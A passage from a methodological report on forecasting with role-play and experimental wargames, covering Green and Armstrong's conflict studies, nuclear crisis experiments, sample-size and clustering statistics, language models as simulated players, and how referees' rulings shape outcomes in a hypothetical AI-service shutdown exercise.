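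The forecasts improved further when Green took the most common decision across all the groups that played a conflict. That decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. The role-players' most common decision was wrong only for the artists' protest, where the government gave in but most groups chose something else. Most organisers of a tabletop exercise have only one run to report, and single runs were much less dependable. They matched the real decision about 62% of the time on average, and only 29% of the time for the artists' protest.

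For his doctorate, Green also tested *structured analogies*, in which experts on conflicts work systematically from similar past cases. These experts were right 45% of the time. Experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time, so inexperience alone does not explain why the students did poorly without role-play.

Green's comparison of role-play with game theorists' forecasts is less informative than it looks. He emailed 558 game theorists, offering no pay, and 21 returned at least one completed questionnaire. Six of those who declined told him that game theory was not suited to the task. He later conceded that there was no evidence the participants had built formal models, so he had tested game theorists' opinions rather than game theory itself. For judging role-play exercises, it is more useful to compare role-play's 62% accuracy with the 28% expected by chance.

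To find the source of the improvement, Armstrong also gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to discuss each situation from the decision-makers' point of view, then predict the result. Their answers were almost identical to those of pairs who had seen no role information. In these two cases, the gain came from the exchange between opposing players. This is good evidence for Schelling's claim that a game can produce something a single analyst cannot, although Schelling was thinking of games with concealed plans and unequal information.

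### Eight conflicts, not 105

The 105 role-play forecasts are not independent tests of whether role-play resembles reality. Ten groups that play the same water dispute, for example, share one description, one list of options and one real outcome. If the forecasts were independent, the 62% average would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If we treat the eight conflicts as the sample instead, their success rates have a standard deviation *s* of about 20.5 points. The usual 95% margin is then 2.36 × *s*/√8, or about 17 points, which gives a range from 45% to 79%. The lower end is still well above chance.

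Green's comparison with the game theorists does account for the clustering. Role-play did better in all eight conflicts. If each method were equally likely to do better in any one conflict, the chance of role-play doing better in all eight would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.004.

Both calculations treat the eight conflicts as a fair sample, which they may not be. Armstrong himself warned that researchers may pick past events because their outcomes were surprising, and ordinary judgement does worst on surprising outcomes. The table gives some support to this worry. In the three conflicts Armstrong used first (the artists, the football players and the supermarkets), students using their judgement averaged 11%, far below the 25% they would have scored by guessing. In the five that Green prepared, they averaged 43%, against 30% for guessing. Role-play's lead over them shrank from 44 points in the first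 set to 23 in the second. If a new conflict resembles Green's five, role-play's advantage will probably be smaller than the overall averages suggest, though still substantial.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, tried to rule out this selection bias. He reasoned that if the selection favoured role-play, its advantage should be greater in conflicts that people found hard to judge. Role-play roughly halved the errors of unaided judgement in both the three easiest and the three hardest conflicts. Green ran a similar check against the game theorists' forecasts and also found little difference. These checks compare conflicts within the sample, so they cannot show how role-play would perform on the ordinary disputes that neither Armstrong nor Green thought worth writing up.

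The football dispute is the best answer to the objection, because Armstrong studied it before anyone knew how it would end. His team based its description on reports from 1 February 1982, before the league's players and club owners began to negotiate. Six of ten role-play sessions ended in a strike, while 27% of the people who gave an opinion expected one. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published Armstrong's prediction on 8 July, and the players later struck for most of the season. This success is stronger evidence than any single replay of a past decision, since hindsight could not have shaped the description or the choice of case. But it is one event, and a 60% forecast would have been easy to excuse if no strike had followed.

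### Set answers and student players

In all eight conflicts the players chose from a list of possible decisions. The researchers compiled the list after the conflict ended, except in the football and nurses' disputes. In the nurses' dispute Green drew the players' attention to the list before they started, so they knew which endings to consider. The real negotiators had to work out for themselves what a settlement could contain.

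The lists of options also oversimplified some outcomes. Green asked five people to read what happened in each conflict and rate every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. In three conflicts, most of them thought that no option fully matched the real decision. On this scale, the role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1. The ranking therefore stays the same when forecasts can get partial credit, but the ratings give little evidence about whether players would have reached the real decision without a list.

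Using students as players is a smaller problem than one might expect. Most of Green's players had no knowledge of the situations and did not resemble the people they played, yet their groups matched the real decision far more often than chance. In the steel company case, he gave eight groups a "natural leader" as chairman and quantitative experts for the technical posts, and assigned roles at random in the other nine. Each set produced five correct forecasts. Armstrong cites an earlier review of political role-playing that found similar results with experts and novices. These results are evidence against Levine's complaint that "ersatz people" spoil a game, at least when the role sheet can convey what the parties want. They are weaker evidence about decisions that depend on technical knowledge or years of experience inside an institution.

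### The commentaries and the search for replications

Armstrong's was the most favourable of several commentaries that the *International Journal of Forecasting* printed with the 2002 paper, but he was hardly neutral. He had been the first to use four of the six conflicts, and much of the role-play data came from his own studies. He also discloses that he expected reviewers to reject the paper for challenging their beliefs, so, with the editor's permission, he promised Green it would be accepted if Green gave reasonable answers to their substantive concerns. Readers can check his arguments against Green's published figures, but his endorsement adds little independent support.

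Gary Bolton objected that designing a role-play already takes some knowledge of game theory, according to a blog summary of the debate, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). He has a point, because someone must decide who the parties are and what each wants. However, Green and Armstrong took much of this from newspapers, a television documentary and the participants themselves, without formal analysis. According to the same summary, George Wright suggested that the students succeeded because people have experience of conflicts in their own lives but see its relevance only when caught up in the role. If he is right, older players should do better, but Green had too few older players to test this.

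In two other commentaries, Erev, Roth and colleagues (*Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, 2002) and Paul Goodwin raised the possibility that game theorists can forecast some kinds of conflict better than others. Green responded by choosing the three new cases for the 2005 study to match the kinds of conflict to which game theorists had applied their methods. The game theorists' accuracy improved to 39% on these cases, but role-play reached 63%.

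Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of the concerns threatened his conclusion, and he invited advocates of game theory to repeat the research. Armstrong made a similar appeal. Three years later, Green could find no comparable studies except his own and Armstrong's, and no independent team seems to have repeated the full comparison since. The result therefore rests on the work of two close collaborators who both favoured role-play.

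### Many parties and famous crises

Role-play did no better than opinion polls in a much larger exercise that Armstrong examined. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia have held mock conventions, playing states, interest groups and politicians, to predict whom the party out of office will nominate for president. By 1984 they had named the right candidate 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests for which polls also existed, the convention's choice and the leader in the polls each won the nomination eight times. Armstrong concludes that role-play works best with two sides, because a large cast is hard to match to the real participants.

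International crises add the problem that players may recognize a famous case. Hermann and Hermann (1967), in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, simulated perhaps the most studied crisis in history. They describe a simulation as a simplified copy of selected parts of a system, whose interactions can carry it to a state very different from its starting point. Replaying 1914 is demanding in this respect because players have to move from a tense peace to a general war, or avoid one, through their own decisions.

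Such a case is hard to disguise. A player who recognises 1914 also knows that war followed, and may steer towards war to match the history or away from it to do better than the real leaders. Green could drop a forecaster who recognised a case, but in role-play one player who recognises it can influence the whole group. One of his steel company players did recognise that case, but she kept what she knew to herself and did not remember the decision, whereas most people would remember how the summer of 1914 ended.

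Even with a perfect disguise, the result would be hard to interpret, because a single historical outcome can't show whether the game is accurate. If eight groups out of ten kept the peace, the game might be a poor model of how the leaders behaved, or the 1914 crisis might have been of a kind that usually ends peacefully but in that case did not. Choosing players whose personalities resemble the leaders' could remove one possible source of error, but this ambiguity would remain. Green's approach of replaying several conflicts and counting how often the role-play matches the actual outcome is a better test of accuracy, even though each of his conflicts was far less important.

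### What carries over to a government or an AI company

The conflict that Green removed from his 2005 study, the Panalba case, is the closest to a decision about withdrawing a dangerous product. Armstrong's players acted as the board of the drug company Upjohn. An unbiased group of medical scientists had unanimously advised taking the company's drug off the market, and the board had 45 minutes to choose a response. None of the 83 groups, in twelve countries, withdrew the drug. Most (76%) chose to keep selling it and fight the regulators by legal and political means, as Upjohn had done. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, with no assigned role, only 2% chose to keep selling it.

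Brief and colleagues, whose results Armstrong reports, found that discussion also affected the decision. They asked 44 people to play a board member who could not attend the meeting and to send in a vote. Of these, 39% voted to withdraw the drug, but when participants met as boards, no board voted to withdraw it. An AI company that polls its managers individually about withdrawing a faulty model may therefore get a more cautious answer than the same managers would give in a meeting.

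The Panalba case does not show that role-play can be used to predict which companies will resist regulators and which will give way. Armstrong wrote the case to make its extreme nature obvious, and the real company, Upjohn, did resist. If he had based a disguised case on a firm that withdrew its drug promptly, the role-played boards might have fought the regulators just as often and been wrong nearly every time. Testing this would require pairs of similar conflicts that ended differently, and neither Green nor Armstrong reports any.

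Green's results carry over best to disputes in which two parties with opposed interests negotiate over a few known options. A ministry and an AI developer bargaining over who pays for a repair would fit quite well. The hospital exercise fits less well, because its cabinet must first work out what has gone wrong, and hospitals, lawyers, newspapers and patients all affect the result. Its players also have no list of possible outcomes that includes the right one. None of the eight conflicts tested how well a group diagnoses a technical fault, so readers should not assume the 62% success rate applies to a cabinet's decision to shut a service down.

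A company may ignore a role-play's result even when its own staff play the roles. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the competing companies. In these roles, the executives behaved so differently from how they expected the market to behave that the company ignored the exercise. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is one person's recollection after the event, and a company whose exercise had misled it would have less reason to tell the story.

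Some of the method would transfer at little cost. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them using a second, independently written description of the situation. He would also tell some players to act as they themselves would in the role and others to act as they think the real person would, and he would trust the forecast less if the two sets of results differed. Green estimates that ten role-play forecasts cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours for writing the description. Once the hospital scenario has been written, nine more runs with student players would together cost much less than the first.

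A government could also run the kind of test that Armstrong ran on the football dispute. It could pick a real negotiation with a known date, such as the renewal of the contract for the hospital service, run the role-play several months earlier and deposit the forecast with an outside body. After a dozen such negotiations, it would know how often the forecasts were right for its own institutions, in cases chosen before anyone knew the outcome.

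## Experiments that run the same game many times

Green and Armstrong repeated each role-play to see how often groups made the same decision as the real parties. In an experimental game, researchers repeat a scenario to measure how one change to it affects players' decisions. They recruit many groups and randomly assign each to one version of the scenario. In the hospital exercise, half of the cabinets might read that the developer promises a repair by morning, and the other half that she cannot say how long a repair will take. The rest of the scenario and the facilitator's script stay the same. If far more cabinets postpone the shutdown after reading the promise, the promise is probably the cause, because random assignment tends to spread cautious players and forceful chairmen evenly between the two versions.

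### A nuclear crisis with 115 cabinets

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players in 115 teams through the same crisis, the International Crisis Wargame. They ran it online and at ten locations, including Stanford University, Sandia National Laboratories, Norway and Argentina, in sessions of about three hours. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power with an equally strong neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State seizes a disputed region. In the second, which most teams also played, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. After each scenario, the team wrote a response plan in its own words and chose from a list of sixteen actions. No opponent reacted and no referee ruled on the results.

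The researchers varied what teams knew about the networks that control nuclear weapons. Some teams had an *exploit*, a way to hack into Other State's network and block a nuclear launch. Others had a *vulnerability*, meaning Other State could do the same to them. The remaining teams had both or neither. The two handouts used almost identical wording, so teams had equal reason to doubt an exploit whether it was theirs or Other State's.

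| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Nuclear weapons used, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Teams with only the vulnerability never used them in either scenario, although many strategists had expected a state afraid of losing control of its weapons to use them early. In the second scenario, 48% of the players in those teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. The exploit had the opposite effect. More than 80% of the teams that had it used it in the second scenario, often as part of a wider attack on Other State's nuclear forces. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude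 that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's.

Their article reports percentages without significance tests, so the probabilities given here are this report's rough estimates. About half of the 97 teams that played the second scenario had the exploit, including all of the roughly nine teams that used nuclear weapons. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of such a split would be under 1%. The gap between 21% and 11% is only two or three teams, so it is weak evidence on whether the vulnerability restrained teams that also had the exploit. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is also weak evidence, because with about 57 teams on each side, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five.

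Nuclear alerts also varied widely between locations. In the first scenario, seven of the twelve teams in Argentina went on alert, compared with two of thirteen in one session at the US Naval War College and none of seven at Tufts University. Eight of the twelve teams in Argentina had the exploit, compared with only four of the thirteen in that Naval War College session. If teams had gone on alert at their location's average rate, whether or not they had the exploit, this uneven mix would account for about 3 points of the 11-point gap between teams with and without it. Organisers can prevent this by using each version equally often in every session.

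### SIGNAL: 425 games without a referee

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, went further in standardising play. In their game, SIGNAL, three people compete through a web browser on a map of hexagons, scoring points over five rounds for building, gaining resources and keeping territory. The rules are fixed, so the game needs no referee. The players came from a convenience sample, a social science laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

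In every game, two of the three players had nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, which each destroy six hexagons. In the other 216 games, they also had "tailored" weapons: a low-yield one that destroys a single hexagon, and one that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Some strategists argue that such weapons make nuclear war more likely because using them seems less terrible, while others argue that they strengthen deterrence.

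Reddie and Goldblum estimated the chance *p* that a game would include any nuclear use with a logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b₀* + *b₁x*

Here *x* is 1 if the players had tailored weapons and 0 if they did not. The estimates were *b₀* = 0.981 and *b₁* = 0.021, so players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games with or without the tailored ones. The standard error of *b₁* was 0.218, about ten times the estimate. If we hold the share of games with nuclear use at 73% without tailored weapons, the 95% confidence interval for the share with them runs from about 64% to 81%. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but tailored weapons could have moderately raised or lowered nuclear use. Reddie and Goldblum nevertheless write that nuclear use "appears more likely" with tailored weapons, which an estimate this uncertain does not support.

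They also surveyed 208 people, who read about similar situations (a foreign military base, a cyber attack and a nuclear threat) and recommended responses. About 33% of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64% of those who also had tailored weapons. (These figures use the coefficient in the article's table, 1.316. The text gives 1.136, which does not fit the rest of the model.) The 95% ranges for the effects in the game and the survey do not overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

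The survey may have exaggerated the effect because respondents gave up nothing by recommending an option and could choose as many as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only the respondents who ranked a nuclear option first, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. In SIGNAL, players spend resources on weapons and face opponents who can strike back. But an effect may have been hard to detect in the game because most groups used nuclear weapons anyway. We cannot tell which method comes closer to the behaviour of real governments, since no government has faced this choice.

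Rates of nuclear use also differ sharply between the two games. In the International Crisis Wargame, the rate was zero in the first scenario and 9% in the second, compared with 73% in SIGNAL. Part of the gap comes from counting, because a SIGNAL game gives two armed players several rounds in which to use a weapon, while a cabinet writes a single plan. The incentives also differ, because a SIGNAL player loses only points on a coloured map and knows when the game will end, so nobody can retaliate after the last round. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, nuclear use fell to about 63%, still far above the rate for the cabinets. Neither game's figures are a sound basis for claims about how governments tend to act. At most, each experiment shows how a change affects choices within its own format.

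### Planned actions and threats

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a newer game, Tantalus, designed to record attacks that players plan and then abandon. A player first chooses an action, then sees any threats from the other players and may change the choice. In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats deterred planned cyber attacks about as often as physical ones, but players made far fewer threats against cyber attacks. Threats of cyber retaliation were less effective than nuclear threats. The article gives no percentages for these results.

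Recording the first choice is clearly better than asking players afterwards what they would have done. But a player who knows she can revise her choice may begin with an attack she does not intend to keep, so the first choice can overstate how aggressive she would have been without a threat. The players also decide whom to threaten. If they mostly threaten opponents who already look dangerous, comparing threatened with unthreatened players will mix the effect of the threat with the reasons for making it. Assigning threats at random would solve this second problem but would take some decisions away from the players.

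Surveys are another way to check a game's findings. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals respond to the shooting down of an aircraft, which was a drone in some games and crewed in others. Lin-Greenberg then tested the findings with a survey experiment. A result that appears in both a game and a survey is less likely to be due to the peculiarities of either method, but both may leave out the same thing, such as the fear of losing office.

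### How many runs are enough?

Suppose all the cabinets in a series of exercises postpone the shutdown. The earlier calculation for *n* unanimous runs gave a one-sided lower bound on the true frequency *p*. A two-sided 95% interval is a little stricter, because it leaves only 2.5% on each side:

*pⁿ* = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

When an outcome occurs in four runs out of four, the lower bound on its true frequency is about 40%, so all four cabinets could postpone even if most cabinets would not. For ten out of ten, the bound rises to about 69%. (For five runs, the earlier bound of 55% drops to 48%.) The same method works for events that never occur in the runs. None of the 115 teams in the first scenario used nuclear weapons, which implies that the true frequency for such teams is below about 3%, provided that the teams are independent.

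Comparing two versions of a scenario takes many more groups. Imagine that 30% of cabinets postpone the shutdown when the developer gives no date, and that her promise of a repair by morning would raise this to 60%. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A standard formula for the number of groups needed for each version is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

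where *p₁* = 0.30, *p₂* = 0.60 and *m* is their average, 0.45. The top of the fraction comes to about 3.78 and the bottom is 0.09, so *n* is about 42. The organisers therefore need 84 cabinets in all, or 840 people if each has ten members. If the promise raises the share only from 30% to 45%, they need about 163 cabinets for each version. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the cost.

Most organisers could not afford to run the afternoon exercise 84 times with a referee and a notetaker each time. They could instead have many small teams work on a written plan at once, as Schneider and colleagues did. Six sessions, each with fourteen teams of five, would need 420 players. Organisers can also test two changes together, as in the nuclear crisis game, where every team helped to measure the effects of both the exploit and the vulnerability. This design measures the overall effect of each change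 well, but finding out whether one change alters the effect of the other takes far more teams.

### Why the group is the unit

If a cabinet of ten postpones the shutdown, the researcher has observed one decision. The ministers hear the same arguments and respond to the same chairman, so their agreement does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use once by game, with 425 observations, and again by player, with the 850 players who had nuclear weapons. The estimated effect was 0.021 both times, but the standard error fell from 0.218 to 0.154. The second analysis seems to have assigned each game's outcome to both of its nuclear-armed players, which adds no information. Entering every game twice would reduce the standard error by the same amount, and the other published figures for the two models also fit this explanation. The conclusion didn't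 change here, because the effect was far from significant in both analyses. With a larger estimate, the smaller standard error could have made a chance result appear statistically significant.

Private answers in a questionnaire do vary within a group, but they are still related. If each group has *m* members and the correlation between their answers is *r*, then *N* players are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

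independent people. With 42 groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the 210 players are worth about 95. A researcher can use such answers to see how far a group's decision hides disagreement. One player in the nuclear crisis reported that colleagues had overruled and impeached the head of the executive for pushing to use nuclear weapons, which the team's plan alone would not have revealed.

### When runs are not independent

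Organisers often improve a scenario between runs. If the first cabinet never asks who has the legal power to suspend the service, they may add a legal adviser before the second. Later cabinets will probably discuss the law more, and a report that pools all the runs may present this as a common concern of ministers. Organisers should therefore count and report the runs of each version separately. Changes between runs could also affect the results of RAND's repeated exercises on AI crises.

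*Shared organisers* can also make runs resemble one another. A facilitator who expects a shutdown may call for a decision just as the group begins to favour one, and will probably do this in every run. In the International Crisis Wargame, facilitators had to read from a script and could not add information. But a single script can still steer every group the same way, so organisers need to test different wordings too.

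*Repeat players* carry decisions from one run to the next. An official who played in June may tell teammates in September how the scenario ends, or propose the shutdown immediately because it worked last time. Players can also talk to colleagues who will play the following week. Schneider and colleagues sometimes seated several teams at separate tables in one room, and saw no collaboration and no difference in results. Organisers who expect more contact can run all the groups on the same day.

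These links can make a large number of runs much less informative. Suppose that ten cabinets postpone the shutdown, but five come from one ministry and five from another, and officials within each ministry always decide alike. The ten runs then contain only two independent observations, and the lower bound falls from 69% to √0.025, or about 16%.

### Experts, students and the public

Researchers usually recruit whoever is available, and officials are expensive to bring together. In the International Crisis Wargame, 56% of the players described themselves as senior professionals, but only 16% had expertise in nuclear matters. Nuclear experts did not clearly restrain their teams. In the second scenario, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 without one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with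 a large effect of expertise in either direction.

Reddie and Goldblum found that SIGNAL games differed little overall whether more or fewer players had a degree, knew about nuclear issues or had worked in national security. Among the few exceptions, players used high-yield weapons more in games with more national security workers, and women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first. These exceptions are suggestive at best, because they examined many characteristics across several models, and some will pass a significance test by chance. Reddie and Goldblum also cite a study by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that found little quantitative evidence of a gap between elites and the public.

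Together with Green's success with students, these results weaken the objection that only officials can give useful answers, but they do not establish that anyone will do. Many more people work in national security than advise a head of government, and a real adviser playing SIGNAL has few chances to use her expertise. Expertise should matter more when players must notice that a proposed order is illegal or that a technical promise is implausible. An organiser could run most of the hospital groups with students and the rest with officials, assign both versions of the developer's message within each set, and check whether the promise changes decisions in the same direction in both sets. If it does not, the student results should not be applied to ministers.

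### Language models as players

Researchers could repeat a game many times at almost no cost by using language models as players, if the models decided as people do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with those of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People and models played the same game separately. In the game, an American carrier group faces Chinese maritime militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the team advises the president on the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team plans its response to China.

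The researchers varied the accuracy of the weapon, the training of its crew and whether China wanted to escalate. For each setup they ran 80 simulated games in which a model wrote the whole team's discussion and then chose the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, judged by a test of statistical significance. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

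The simulated discussions differed more clearly from human ones. The characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the decisions, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use simulated players to learn how the choice of players affects an exercise. Longer discussions made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but they also made all three models choose too many actions.

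These results are dated because OpenAI has since released several generations of models, and a current one may not share GPT-3.5's preferences or its wooden dialogue. The match with experts did not improve steadily from one model to the next, so a newer model may not be a better stand-in. Using one as a player therefore requires repeating the comparison with people for that model and that type of decision. Language models can also serve as referees, which is a different task with its own sources of error.

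Even with a better model, repeated runs would not be independent evidence about how officials behave. Eighty runs of one model are like eighty interviews with one person who forgets each conversation. More runs would measure more precisely how consistently the model responds to the scenario, but they would not show how officials differ from one another or from the model. Lamparth and colleagues also reused the same ten simulated teams when they compared settings, which was a sensible way to find the effect of a setting but further reduced the variety among players.

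Even the human teams' results need cautious interpretation. China's attitude had a detectable effect on the experts' decisions, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. If the 48 teams were split evenly, each comparison had 24 teams per side. That would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams making a given choice, and a much lower chance of detecting smaller effects that would still matter to a navy.

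### What another team needs to repeat the experiment

Schneider and colleagues have made their replication files public, and the Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative offers the materials for running the game. Another team can therefore repeat the calculations, which can expose statistical errors, and run the game with new groups, which is the only way to learn whether the result depended on the first players. Small details such as team size need to be published too. The archive record, *International Crisis Stability War Game*, lists teams of three to five players, whereas the article lists four to six. Anyone repeating the game would need to know which is right, since a larger team may be slower to agree on a risky plan.

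The rules must also be detailed enough that two organisers would run the same game. Slides from Connections UK recommend giving players the rules instead of using a referee, recording their actions and communications clearly, and keeping the researchers out of data collection. The last measure reduces the risk that someone hoping for a certain result will hint at it. If the hospital exercise needs a referee, the organisers can write down her rulings in advance, for example that a shutdown before four o'clock doubles waiting times. They would then have to decide what happens when a cabinet thinks of something the list does not cover.

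Transcripts and written plans need at least two coders, working separately and without knowing which version each group had. Schneider and colleagues read the written plans for signs of an attack on Other State's nuclear forces and found them in 43 plans from the second scenario. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber exploit, 19 combined it with other attacks and 4 did without it. This reading supports one of their main conclusions, and phrases such as "gain advantage" leave room for judgement. Suppose two people sort 40 hospital transcripts into those that postpone the shutdown and those that do not, and agree on 34. They agree 85% of the time, but if each puts half of the transcripts in each category, they would agree on 50% by chance. A common measure called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

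(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The coders should then discuss the six disputed cases and publish both the score and the rules they used to settle them.

*Advance registration* means filing the hypotheses, the main outcome and the planned analysis with an outside body before the first run. This helps when a game has many outcomes. For example, sixteen actions in two scenarios allow 32 comparisons between teams with and without an exploit. If the exploit had no effect, about 1.6 of these would be expected to pass a test at the 5% level by chance, and a researcher could come up with a plausible explanation for them. The registration should also fix the number of groups and the reasons for excluding any. Reddie and Goldblum excluded games that ended before three full rounds or that a player had left early. This is reasonable, but if losing a nuclear exchange makes people quit, the rule could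 remove the games that matter most.

### What control costs

Schneider and colleagues ran their game without an opponent so that they could compare teams fairly. Nobody in the game could respond to a cyber attack, misread a nuclear alert or offer a deal, so the experiment measures first reactions to a crisis but not how the crisis escalates. Some players saved the exploit for a later move that never came. SIGNAL has opponents, but its players can take only the actions that the software allows. It can produce the misunderstandings that Schelling valued but not a new idea such as the Washington–Moscow hotline.

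Players still find ways around the controls. The teams that invented an exploit behaved as if they had been given one, which probably reduced the measured effect of having one. Other teams planned to repair their vulnerability, though the handout gave them no way to do it. Despite the abstract names, 59% of players said in the survey that they had thought of a particular country. Their answers ranged from India and Pakistan to Venezuela, so players with the same handout had different conflicts in mind.

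Strict designs leave some room for discovery. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* compares a good experimental game to chess, where firm rules allow great creativity. This holds for strategy within the rules, but a government facing a new kind of incident may need an action that no designer has listed. In the nuclear crisis game, such ideas came mainly from the plans that teams wrote in their own words. Several vulnerable teams decided to hand launch authority to lower commanders, or to automate retaliation, so that a cyber attack could not disarm them. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a successful attack on the control network alone. Even if few teams wrote such plans, they support the claim that governments could respond in these ways, which analysts can examine further.

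Free-play games leave more room for such ideas. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations draws on free-play games at the Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Those games included far more senior people and far more interaction than a three-hour experiment, but they yielded only a handful of outcomes to compare. An organiser with a limited budget could run one or two free-play versions of the hospital exercise to see what cabinets try to do, list the common choices on a short form, and then use that form with 84 groups. An open line for "other action" would be easy to add, and if many groups used it, the organisers would learn that their list was missing something important.

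## How referees shape the outcome

Green's role-plays and the nuclear crisis experiment with 115 cabinets had no referees. They did not need them, because negotiators who agree on a pay rise produce the outcome themselves, and a cabinet that only writes a plan never learns what the plan would do. When a cabinet shuts down an AI service, however, a referee has to tell it what happened, because the effects would occur in hospitals and server rooms outside the exercise. We therefore cannot apply the success rates from Green's tests to exercises that depend on a referee's rulings.

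### One order under six methods

Suppose an intruder has taken control of the AI service in a new version of the hospital scenario, and the acting prime minister orders a shutdown. The order works only if the developer locks the intruder out, the hospitals then disconnect their systems, and paper referrals are running by evening.

Under *fixed rules*, the referee looks up a result that the designers wrote down in advance. One rule might be that a shutdown works only if the order comes before four o'clock. Computers can apply such rules on a much larger scale. *War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the record of a meeting at the US Naval War College, describes a combat model that simulates thirty days of fighting between twenty brigades within seconds. But fixed rules don't cover orders the designers did not foresee, such as keeping the service open for emergency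 cases only.

With *free judgement*, the referee hears the order and announces what follows. She may rule that the developer obeys but two hospitals miss the message and stay connected. Pete Pellegrino, who leads refereeing at the Naval War College, told the forum that experts who judge this way are also following rules. Each expert builds those rules from personal experience, so another expert's may be quite different.

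*Tables and dice* limit the referee's judgement. A table might give a hospital six chances in ten of disconnecting in time if its staff have rehearsed, and three in ten if they have not. The referee decides which row applies and rolls a ten-sided die. The College's Halsey Alfa games, about naval war in the Pacific, use tables based on real operations, exercises, intelligence and earlier games. Every team can consult them. But Craig Koerner of the Halsey programme says nobody knows how to model a headquarters overwhelmed by events. Game designers have far fewer past cases from which to build a table for a government facing a compromised AI service.

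In an *argued matrix game*, the player acting as prime minister must give reasons why the shutdown will work, for example that the contract requires the developer to keep an emergency switch. The player for the developer may reply that the intruder controls the switch too. The referee weighs the arguments, sometimes adds a die roll, and decides whether the shutdown works. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the American research organisation CNA, recommends this method for small groups and for subjects where nobody knows the numbers a model would need. Its weakness is that rulings may favour fluent players over quieter, better-informed ones.

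A *group vote* distorts the voters' opinions. If all eight members of a panel think a step has a 40% chance of success, and each votes for the likelier result, the step always fails, whereas at 60% it always succeeds. A panel can avoid this by averaging its members' estimates and rolling a die against the average.

In a *scripted continuation*, the next inject arrives whatever the cabinet has ordered. The intruder reaches a second hospital network, for example, even if the cabinet closed the service an hour earlier. RAND wrote the second turn of its AI crisis exercises in advance, so every group gets the same second problem.

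| Method | Realism | Speed | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Only as good as the designers' foresight | Immediate | High |
| Free judgement | Can cover any order, within one person's knowledge | Quick for a few orders, slow for hundreds | Low, unless the referee records her reasoning |
| Tables and dice | Good where past cases exist | Quick once the referee has chosen a row | High for the odds, lower for the choice of row |
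| Argued matrix game | Draws on everyone's knowledge, but rewards eloquence | Slow | Low |
| Group vote | Tends to remove unlikely outcomes | Quick | Depends on who votes |
| Scripted continuation | Poor if the order should have changed events | Immediate | Very high |

Referees in large games have little time to consider each order. In Global 14B, one of the College's games, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the referees turned them into 214 pieces of feedback. Burns and colleagues note that a schedule of two moves a day leaves about two hours for each round of rulings, and that sorting the orders can take a third of that time. Ruling on 683 orders one at a time in two hours would leave about ten seconds for each. The referees therefore look for patterns and combine many orders into a plausible story, which makes it hard to trace a result to any one decision.

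### How a belief becomes a finding

The shutdown needs three steps to succeed in turn. If *q₁*, *q₂* and *q₃* are the chances that the referee gives to each, the chance that the whole plan works is

*P* = *q₁* × *q₂* × *q₃*

If a shutdown requires three steps and the referee gives each a 30% chance, it will succeed in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of runs. At 60% per step, it will succeed in 21.6% of runs, eight times as often, even if the players are equally skilled and give the same orders.

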